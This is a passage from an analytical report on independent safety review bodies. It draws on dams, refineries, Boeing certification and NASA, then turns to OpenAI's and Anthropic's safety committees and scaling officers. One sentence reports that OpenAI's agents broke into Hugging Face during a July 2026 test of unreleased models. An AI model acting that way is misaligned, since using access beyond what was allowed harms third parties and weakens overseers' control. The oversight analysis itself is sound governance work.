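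But the boards were only one part of Alberta's system. The owners had qualified staff and hired experienced designers, who checked during construction whether the dams behaved as predicted. The regulator's own engineers reviewed the designs, and another engineer reassessed each dam about every five years. Morgenstern observed that the same regulator had less success with a different group of companies. This makes it hard to credit the boards with the good record, because companies that welcome outside critics probably also manage their dams better in other ways.

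Morgenstern also judged that weak engineering was the most common basic cause of 15 tailings incidents in which he had been involved. About half of the incidents involved a poor understanding of how wet material can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid, and about 40% involved inadequate investigation of the site. He had expected that operators and regulators could rely on competent engineers, but concluded that this trust had been broken.

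His findings support having more review. They also suggest that a board can ask for more boreholes when a company has investigated a site badly, but is less likely to correct a mistake that its members share with the designers. Morgenstern's criticism of his own profession is particularly persuasive because he is a prominent engineer who has long advocated boards. But his table does not record which of the 15 sites had boards, so it cannot show how many failures boards prevent.

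He thought the most dangerous mine dams need a board of three or four members, while some dams pose so little risk that they need none. He wanted companies to define the board's duties and protect its members against lawsuits over matters outside those duties. He also wanted them to decide how to keep commercial secrets while making safety information public. He thought the regulator should receive the board's reports, much as the British nuclear regulator receives committee minutes.

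The consultancy Riskope, which advises mining companies, argues that publishing the reports more widely exposes the companies, inspectors and board members to more legal claims, some of them frivolous. That risk is as much a reason to protect board members from lawsuits as to keep the reports secret. Riskope has also seen boards help to change the figures used in a dam's analysis, which it considers outside their role.

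In January 2019 a tailings dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed about 270 people. An outside firm hired by the owner, the mining company Vale, had certified the dam as stable months earlier. The firm was not a review board, but the case is another reason to doubt certificates that owners pay for.

In 2020 the mining industry's main international council, the United Nations Environment Programme and a group of investors issued a global standard for tailings dams. Companies that follow it must have an independent review board for every dam whose failure would have very high or extreme consequences. This has greatly increased demand for qualified members, but few engineers have the necessary experience, so the same people may end up on many boards. If they share a mistaken belief about how clay behaves, they will now apply it to more dams.

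### Refineries: a panel with a boundary

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped from a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

In August, before finishing its investigation, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) urged BP to form an independent panel to examine safety at its refineries. The CSB investigates industrial accidents but cannot issue fines or orders. BP agreed and appointed James Baker, a former secretary of state, to lead the panel. In a statement welcoming the appointment, the CSB said that BP would pay for the panel, let it hire its own staff and consultants, and give it full access to documents and facilities. Because BP had made these promises in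 public, it could not easily deny the panel resources.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) had 11 members with varied backgrounds, including Nancy Leveson, an expert on the safety of complex systems, Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and Glenn Erwin, a trade unionist. The panel found serious deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries, not just the one that had exploded. It criticised BP for treating a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. A refinery can prevent many falls and cuts without making an explosion less likely. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the CSB's chairman praised the panel's work as thorough, independent and credible. Merritt had called for the panel, but her agency had investigated the same accident and could compare the panel's findings with its own.

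The panel reported no evidence that BP had deliberately held back spending on safety to cut costs. The CSB disputed this and blamed drastic cost-cutting at Texas City, as CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported. Both may be right, because managers can cut a whole refinery's budget without intending to make it unsafe, and the equipment will still deteriorate. The panel's finding was less reassuring than it sounded, since the effect of the cuts matters more than the intention when trying to prevent another explosion.

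The panel also tried to make sure that BP would carry out its recommendations after the panel disbanded. Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices* reports that the panel asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report to the board each year on progress, and the board would publish its own annual account. BP chose Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel. He already knew the refineries and what the panel had meant by its advice, and he did not report to the refinery managers. But he had also overlooked whatever the panel had overlooked.

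Serious problems persisted despite Wilson's presence. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed fining BP $87 million, mainly for what it said was BP's failure to correct hazards at Texas City as agreed after the explosion. BP disputed the charges but paid about $50 million the following year to settle part of the case. Unlike the agency's inspectors, who could impose penalties, Wilson could only report.

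On 20 April 2010 gas and oil burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig working on it. Eleven people died and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. The monitor had no responsibility for the well. The CSB had asked for a review of refineries because a refinery had exploded. The panel stayed within that remit and based the monitor's job on the panel's recommendations. Each decision was reasonable, but together they limited independent scrutiny to one of BP's businesses.

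The mistake the panel had identified also occurred outside that business. Hours before the explosion, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were aboard to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day's work. Anyone who had read the panel's report should have known that this record was a poor measure of the risk of a blowout.

Still, a wider remit might not have prevented the accident. The crew misread a critical pressure test on the day of the explosion, and directors in London could not have corrected them by reading an annual report. A monitor for drilling could have asked earlier whether crews knew how to interpret such tests and who had to approve changes to the plan. That day, BP needed somebody on hand who knew enough to question the result and had the authority to stop work.

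BP moved in that direction in September 2010, when it announced a central safety division with staff in its operating businesses and the power to intervene in their technical work. It later hired a second independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to check how it was carrying out the recommendations of its own investigation into the well. BP brought a similar arrangement to drilling only after another fatal accident, five years after Texas City.

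### Aircraft: employees who act for the regulator

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They cite the poor record of other industries in which companies assess themselves, and argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Delegated certification is the most literal example, because a manufacturer's employees decide on the government's behalf whether the company's products meet the rules.

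The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the system because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design better. The FAA authorises a company to manage a unit of employees who make some of the FAA's findings. These delegates are supposed to represent the FAA while they do so, but the company still pays and promotes them. Boeing's authorisation dates from 2009, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Under the older system, many delegates dealt directly with the FAA.

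In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and many FAA engineers did not understand how it now worked. The FAA had also delegated much of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing.

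The transportation committee of the House of Representatives published the findings of its investigation in 2020. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without warning, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several delegates knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The delegates may not all have understood what the test meant, and the rules did not clearly oblige them to report it. But it had revealed the kind of problem that the FAA most needed to know about and relied on delegates to report.

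The committee also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. A survey cannot measure how often pressure changed a decision, but the number of formal complaints is an even worse guide, because a delegate who signs an approval against their better judgement has little reason to admit it.

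In December 2020, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose as delegates, made it illegal to interfere with their work, and ordered an expert review of companies with this delegated authority. According to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024), the panel looked at each company that held this authority for designing and producing large passenger aircraft, and paid particular attention to Boeing's production and safety culture.

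The ODA Expert Review Panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations in its report to the FAA and Congress on 26 February 2024. Seven weeks earlier, the cover over an unused door had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts, but the review had begun long before that. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers, and that employees who checked the company's aircraft doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) notes that these employees included the delegates.

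Boeing had already reorganised the management of its delegates, and the experts thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still punish a delegate through pay or through the rankings that determined who would lose work first in a downturn.

Boeing's wider system for managing safety had problems too. The Senate Commerce Committee stressed that Boeing's employees did not thoroughly understand its procedures, and called for a system "with teeth" to replace the voluntary one. Complicated procedures can discourage workers from reporting problems even when nobody intends to retaliate, because they may not know where to report them or whether anyone will respond.

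The FAA gave Boeing six months to review the recommendations and draw up a plan with dates for carrying them out, according to American Machinist's *FAA Report Analyzes Safety at Boeing* (2024). In September 2024, the FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. It said it was tracking the completion of each one. Full agreement is a good start, but BP had also accepted its panel's advice, and inspectors still found hazards at Texas City two years later.

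The FAA had meanwhile taken back some of Boeing's authority. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery, and from 2022 they did the same for the 787. In 2024 the FAA also finalised a rule that requires manufacturers to have safety management systems by 2027.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the delegate had found that it did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came almost three years after Congress had outlawed such interference, and it shows that the delegates' fears were realistic. It is not evidence that Boeing's later reforms failed, because the experts were still finishing their review at the time.

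Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA can now regularly compare the work of Boeing's delegates with that of its own inspectors on the same types of aircraft, which it could not do before the crashes. If the inspectors find many more faults in their weeks than the delegates do in theirs, the FAA will have reason to suspect that the delegates are missing problems or not reporting them. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider authorisation in 2025, for three years instead of the usual five, so Boeing's employees are still making findings on the government's behalf in 2026.

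## What makes independence and expertise real, and how long do they last?

Louis Berger, which checked the design of the Miami footbridge, was formally independent because it was a separate company from the designer. But the designer had chosen the firm and negotiated its fee down. Engineers, standards bodies and auditors have written rules to distinguish real independence from this formal kind.

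### The formal rules

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for people who check critical software divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005). Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they must first make sure it has no faults that would hide faults in the software. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and report their findings without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

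IEEE grades five common arrangements on these three parts.

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A firm that answers to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
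| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the project team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form is the usual one where a software error could kill people. (The grades come from the 2004 edition. IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition that also covers whole systems and hardware.)

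Some of the grades are debatable. IEEE treats the modified form as financially independent because the main contractor sets aside a separate budget for the checkers. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies study of the space shuttle's software, rates this form as less independent because the same organisation directs and pays both the developers and the checkers. The study has the better argument, because a separate budget protects reviewers only if the people under review can't cut it.

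The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) takes a simpler approach in IEC 61508, its standard for electronic safety systems. How far an assessor must be from the project depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 on which each step demands about ten times more reliability. SIL 1 requires at least an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide by an instrument maker, notes that the right choice at SIL 2 and SIL 3 depends on the circumstances. A new or complicated design is a reason to choose the more distant assessor.

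Omron, which makes industrial controls, cites a note in the standard that lets a company use its own specialists as the independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from the project's. A small company, though, may need to hire an outsider to get even one independent person. ABB, an engineering company, adds that a shortage of competent staff may determine whether a company uses its own people or outsiders. Intertek (2026) offers to act as the independent organisation at SIL 3 and above, so it benefits when companies read the rule strictly.

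The Three Lines Model separates the managers who do the work from the specialists who oversee it, and both from the internal auditors. Schuett notes that most listed companies use the model, although it has critics.

### One assessment under all three

Suppose a chemical company wants a new controller to shut down a reactor when the pressure rises too high. The controller has to meet SIL 3, and the company has never used the design. It gives the assessment to its central safety department, which took no part in the design and reports to the chief executive. The engineering division pays for the department's hours.

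Under the IEC's rule, the department might barely qualify, although the unfamiliar design is a reason to use a separate organisation. Under IEEE's scheme, the department is an internal check with only conditional independence. It is weakest financially, because the engineers could withhold money for investigating questions they find awkward. In the Three Lines Model, the department belongs to the second line. It can challenge the engineers, but it can't give the board independent assurance about a system of checks that it is part of.

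The department then tests the controller on the designers' own simulation, which assumes that the pressure never rises faster than 2 bar per second. A blocked vent could make it rise at 5 bar per second, too fast for the valve to close in time, but the controller passes every test. Hiring another company wouldn't help if it used the same simulation. IEEE's rule on shared tools might help, because the assessors would have to examine the simulation before they trusted it. Internal auditors would probably not think of the vent, since few of them are control engineers. But they could find out who chose the tests and tell the board that the department had examined only what the designers gave it.

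The IEC's rule is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check compliance on an organisation chart. But distance on the chart doesn't reliably show whether reviewers share the designers' assumptions. IEEE's technical independence addresses shared assumptions directly, though it costs more and is harder for an outsider to verify.

### Vaughan's dilemma

All these rules assume that an organisation can make its reviewers suitably independent. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1990 study of NASA's safety bodies before the Challenger accident gives reason to doubt this.

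Vaughan argued that autonomous reviewers have trouble finding things out because they can't be everywhere, may not understand specialised work, and end up relying on the organisation to tell them what is important. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had this difficulty. Reviewers inside the organisation can learn far more, but they depend on it for their money, staff and careers, as NASA's own safety offices did. When a reviewer and an organisation need each other to succeed, a penalty hurts both, so they tend to negotiate.

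In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) disputed the common belief that managers break rules after weighing the gain against the likely punishment. One researcher she cites examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence of such weighing in only two. In her account of Challenger, people at NASA had come to see departures from the rules as normal and acceptable. A reviewer who spends years among such people may come to share that view. Working closely with staff can therefore affect what reviewers notice as well as what they dare to say, and paying reviewers from another budget will not fix what they fail to notice.

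Vaughan's theory has a weakness, which is that it can explain almost any failure: distant reviewers can be said to have known too little, and close ones to have depended too much on the people they reviewed. Successes are a better test, and they show that some bodies have overcome the real difficulty Vaughan identified. The ACRS's members were part-time outsiders, yet they learned enough about the Fermi reactor to ask for the right experiments.

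### Can reviewers have both independence and expertise?

Reviewers can gain much of their independence without losing expertise, for example by having somebody else pay them or by choosing their own questions. Keeping them at a distance from the work, however, makes them less familiar with it. US Air Force officials told the National Academies committee that independent checkers had found errors that everyone else would have missed. But the further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

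One option is IEEE's integrated form, in which reviewers have a separate employer and budget but work beside the developers and see unfinished work. They lose some technical independence because they hear the developers' reasoning before forming their own views, but they learn of problems while changes are still easy to make.

Appointing reviewers from outside an organization helps little if they can't get information from inside it. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a National Academies panel that examined how the FAA estimates the risk of further crashes. After the first 737 MAX accident, the FAA had estimated that the fleet would have about 15 crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the fault, and had let the aircraft keep flying. That estimate, the FAA's most controversial, prompted the review, but the FAA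 declined to discuss it with the panel, which still made 13 recommendations.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Companies often have good reasons to protect secrets, and under this arrangement they could give different auditors different levels of access, or let outsiders read sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues accept that this raises more doubts about independence than hiring an outside firm to do all the auditing. The proposal is sensible, but an auditor who sees only part of the evidence needs some way to learn what is in the rest.

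Rotating members limits how familiar they become with the organization they review, but the board loses some institutional memory. A board of six could appoint members for six years and replace one each year. The average member would have served about three years, and each newcomer would join five colleagues who know the plant. But if only a few people understand the technology, members nearing the end of their terms may hope for jobs with the companies they review, which would make them dependent in a new way.

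A separate budget is simpler to arrange, though organisations often separate the funding only partly. In the early 1990s, the safety office at Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the shuttle programme, but part of its money still came from the programme. A decade later, the Columbia accident investigators found much the same weakness. The budget also has to cover analysts who can do their own calculations, because reviewers without them have to rely on the project's figures and the assumptions behind them.

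### When a review raises confidence and finds nothing

A board with good access and a secure budget can still make an organisation less safe if its reviews make people more confident than the findings justify. The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for such safety work, which would produce much the same result whether or not the danger existed.

Suppose one design in ten is dangerous, and two boards each approve 95% of the safe ones. The first board also approves 90% of the dangerous ones, so a design it approves still has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 10% before review. The second approves only 20% of the dangerous ones, so the chance falls to 2.3%. Managers see the same approval in both cases. If they mistake the first board for the second, they will underestimate the risk by a factor of about four, and may cancel a test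 that would have revealed the fault.

If a fraction *d* of designs is dangerous, and the board approves a fraction *a* of the dangerous designs and *b* of the safe ones, then an approved design is dangerous with probability *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*). When *a* equals *b*, this probability is *d*, so approval provides no information about whether a design is dangerous.

A board can reach that state without anyone being dishonest. The project team writes the summary and decides what goes into it. Board members have only a day to read it, so they correct the wording and ask for missing references. This keeps them busy and makes the document more persuasive. The team then cites their approval in the safety case, and the next committee relies on it. At Davis-Besse, the auditors praised a cleaning job they knew about only from the engineers' report.

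Before a review, members can write down what evidence would make them refuse, and then ask whether they would see that evidence if it existed. An organisation can also test its board by planting a few known errors in the documents and counting how many the members find. IEEE suggests a related measure, the number of faults the checkers found divided by the number anyone found. A low score may mean the checkers are weak, or the developers caught most of the faults themselves. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity, although they are probably easier to find than errors nobody has imagined.

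### A simulation of how authority fades

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to work out whether the technical authority that NASA created after the Columbia accident would last. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), they modelled the shuttle programme as a set of quantities that raise or lower each other over time.

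Their first, simple model had only a few such loops. Successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more often. Success also makes people complacent, so they put less effort into safety. Accidents may not follow for years, so the reduced effort seems harmless at first. In this model, risk rose and fell in cycles, and nobody noticed as it gradually increased. The researchers concluded that managers should examine safety most closely when a programme looks most successful.

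The full model had nine parts, covering risk, safety funding, the skills and numbers of safety staff, the quality of their work, the ageing of the shuttles, the launch rate, learning from incidents, managers' sense of success, and the technical authority itself. The researchers drew on accident reports, books, interviews with current and former NASA employees, and Leveson's long experience with the agency. They tested each part alone before connecting it to the others. For example, they tested that the safety funding part kept funding constant when there was no pressure on the budget or schedule.

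They then ran the model 200 times, each time randomly changing the settings for the technical authority by up to 30% in either direction, and found two patterns.

In more than 75% of the runs, the authority succeeded. Its influence rose quickly to a peak, then slowly declined as people began to think of safety as a solved problem and moved money elsewhere. The decline levelled off and risk stayed low for a long time. In a typical run, a serious accident did not happen until around month 850, when the shuttles and their equipment had aged.

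In the other pattern, the authority also began well but had too few resources or staff, or too little support, and its influence soon collapsed. Accidents followed, and managers responded by spending more on safety. By then the authority's specialists had lost so much credibility that they could do little with the money. The safety staff had more problems than they could handle and issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

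Both patterns start with a rapid rise, so a good first year is little help in telling which one an organisation is in. The researchers looked for earlier warnings. Waivers were a poor one, because they piled up only once risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier warning. When investigators have too many cases, they investigate each less thoroughly, so the corrections are weaker and more incidents follow. Another promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, who usually know which jobs carry influence. A real organisation could track this from its job applications.

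The model also revealed a gap in NASA's design. The senior specialists who held the authority had their own budget and managers, but they relied on information from engineers called trusted agents, who also worked on the projects. The agents therefore had the conflict that Vaughan described, even though the specialists didn't. An earlier version of the model suggested that expertise can be lost unnoticed. In that version, giving more work to contractors barely changed the risk until NASA could no longer oversee them properly, and then the risk rose steeply.

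The 75% is the share of runs that went well under the researchers' assumptions, including their choice to vary the settings by 30%, not the probability that a real technical authority will succeed. They built complacency into the model, so its results cannot confirm that success makes people complacent. They showed that each part behaved sensibly on its own, which is a weaker test than reproducing NASA's record, and they planned more validation. NASA's technical authority programme paid for part of the research. The 850 months is about 71 years, more than twice as long as the shuttle flew. NASA moved most of the authority to its centres in 2006, so nobody can compare the forecast with what the original design would have done. The study is most useful for describing how a reviewer's authority might fade and suggesting some things to watch.

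### Temporary and standing bodies

A temporary body can avoid much of this decline by disbanding before it sets in. It usually has a fresh mandate, the attention of senior people and a decision on hold until it reports, as the Stever panel and the Davis-Besse restart panel did. It loses that influence once the shuttle flies or the reactor restarts.

Temporary bodies look more effective than standing ones partly because of when organisations create them. Most begin after an accident, when everyone knows about the problem, money is available and managers are ready to listen. A standing body also has to work during years without accidents, when problems are hard to see and its budget is easy to cut. A fair comparison would require giving both kinds of body the same unrecognised problem.

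Standing bodies can retain knowledge from past work, but they can also lose their functions while keeping their names. NASA set up a strong safety programme after the Apollo fire of 1967. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld found in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that most of the programme's important functions had disappeared or gone to contractors by the time of the accident. "The title remains, but the essence is gone," they wrote. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board did not find that culture in practice.

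A law can protect a body from abolition, as it has protected the ACRS and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The shuttle's Crew Safety Panel and the engineering group at Davis-Besse had no such protection, and managers ended both. But a law cannot keep a body's members competent. In a history volume published by NASA, the political scientist Todd La Porte lists technical competence among the things an organisation needs to stay reliable for decades.

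An organisation can combine the two kinds by having a standing body keep the record of promises and call in a temporary panel when its members meet something they do not understand. It can also schedule outside reviews in advance, so that its safety work is reviewed even when nothing has gone wrong, and not only after an accident.

The table below compares seven of the engineering and nuclear bodies. Only Louis Berger could itself withhold an approval, and its check was among the clearest failures, so stop authority does little without expertise. Little Harbor and the Stever panel succeeded without stop authority of their own, but both began with a known problem, so we can't tell from these cases how much their design contributed.

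| Body | Access | Expertise | Reported to | Stop authority | Published findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS on the Fermi reactor, 1956 | More than a year with the company's plans | Strong | The Atomic Energy Commission's general manager | No | No | The company agreed to many of the tests, but construction went ahead |
| Safety engineering group at Davis-Besse | At the plant | Missed the corrosion | Engineering manager, later the director of nuclear assurance | No | No | Agreed to another delay in improving access to the reactor lid |
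| Little Harbor at Millstone | Could audit the company's investigations | Consultants approved by the regulator | The regulator and the company | No, but the regulator had it | Yes, at public meetings | Treatment of employees improved and two reactors restarted |
| Stever panel on the shuttle boosters | Designs and test plans | Strong, from outside NASA | NASA's Administrator | No, but he had it | Yes | More demanding tests, and a successful return to flight |
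| NASA's safety offices before Columbia | Attended the meetings on the foam | Too few engineers for their own analysis | Headquarters or their centres, with mostly programme money | None in practice | No | Accepted the managers' analysis |
| Louis Berger on the Miami bridge | The designer's plans | Not qualified for the work | The designer | Could refuse to certify | No | Certified a design with a fatal flaw |
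| BP's refinery panel | Full, at five refineries | Strong and varied | BP and the public | No | Yes | Found serious faults at all five, but hazards remained years later |

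## Which safety review bodies do AI developers have, and what may they do?

AI developers' review bodies are much newer than the nuclear and NASA committees. Most exist only under a company's own policy, which the company can usually change when it likes. The main exception is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had to promise two American states that its safety committee would keep its powers.

### OpenAI's internal group

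OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal body whose role comes from the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack computer systems, and put the results in one report. A second report describes the planned safeguards. The group reads both, judges how much risk would remain and recommends what to do next.

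OpenAI's leaders then decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes a line in OpenAI's framework that lets the leaders decide without the group's participation. The group therefore has no guaranteed right to be heard, which leaves it with less than full advisory power.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, under which the chief executive, Sam Altman, chose the group's members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from removal. Caputo's main worry was that the board needed information from the group to act as a check on the chief executive, but the chief executive controlled the group's membership. He suggested that the board ratify appointments and that OpenAI give the group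 dedicated funding that did not depend on the company's growth.

OpenAI's Preparedness team did the group's technical work, including many of the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two and found that the newer one does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has become dangerous or its safeguards are sufficient. The newer document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, while the older one includes those it uses internally. OpenAI risks a fine in California if it violates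 the newer document, so the group's duties appear in the older one, which has less legal force.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI promised a safety review before a model moves from training to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. But it said only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Read literally, this lets OpenAI choose when to consult either body.

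### The board committee and the agreement with California

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and recommended independent oversight, among other changes. In September the board made it an independent committee without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

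A year later OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of a new for-profit company and appoint its directors. California's attorney general supervises charities and could have objected. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), he agreed not to, and OpenAI accepted conditions that included these:

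- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must sign a contract giving it an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security.
- The committee can demand precautions, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
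- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research access and other help it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

This gives the committee real stop authority. The condition about thresholds is especially useful because OpenAI set its thresholds for dangers it already knew about. If the committee could only check whether a model had crossed them, it would have to approve a model that crossed none but had a new kind of problem.

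It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or testing. The agreement explicitly mentions only releases. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so its right of approval may extend further, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that right. This matters because a power to halt releases would not have prevented an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of unreleased models.

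Unlike a company policy, OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general ends only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his approval. The British nuclear regulator has more control over changes to a safety committee's terms of reference.

OpenAI must also report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, but the agreement does not require it to reveal the committee's decisions. In O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

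The committee may also have too little staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to support their oversight, although it had hired people to work on its grants. The Foundation could ask the company to lend it engineers, but those engineers would be reviewing their colleagues' work.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

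According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the agreement's first year, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, including Kolter, within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

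The overlap gives the nine conflicting duties. If they are deciding whether to delay a profitable model because it might help people write computer viruses, they must ignore the lost revenue, because this is a safety question. When they set the model's price an hour later, they may consider revenue again. The agreement requires them to attend annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise the conflict but can't remove it. The company's own compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers.

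The problem extends to the committee. O'Brien reported in November 2025 that its three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board. If all three have stayed, they still hold a majority of the five seats now that Christiano has joined. The critics also report that D'Angelo owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement.

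Christiano brings expertise that a part-time committee needs. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and he later founded a research nonprofit in the same field. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would keep his job at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. The committee therefore gained his expertise partly by taking it away from the government's own testing.

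### Anthropic's officer and trust

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the main review roles belong to a senior employee called the responsible scaling officer and to a separate trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets out their powers. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

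The officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, checks major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and interprets its wording. The officer therefore has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group but, by helping to make the decisions, is more like a senior manager responsible for safety than a review body. The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

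The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the work. Its members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it elects some of the company's directors. Under the policy, the Trust usually receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. With the report, it receives their decisions and the internal criticism.

The board and the trust must each approve going ahead when the case for it depends heavily on marginal risk. This is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Requiring more approval here makes sense because every developer could use this argument to excuse itself. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major enough role, and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. Anthropic could probably avoid the trust's veto by justifying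 its decision mainly on other grounds.

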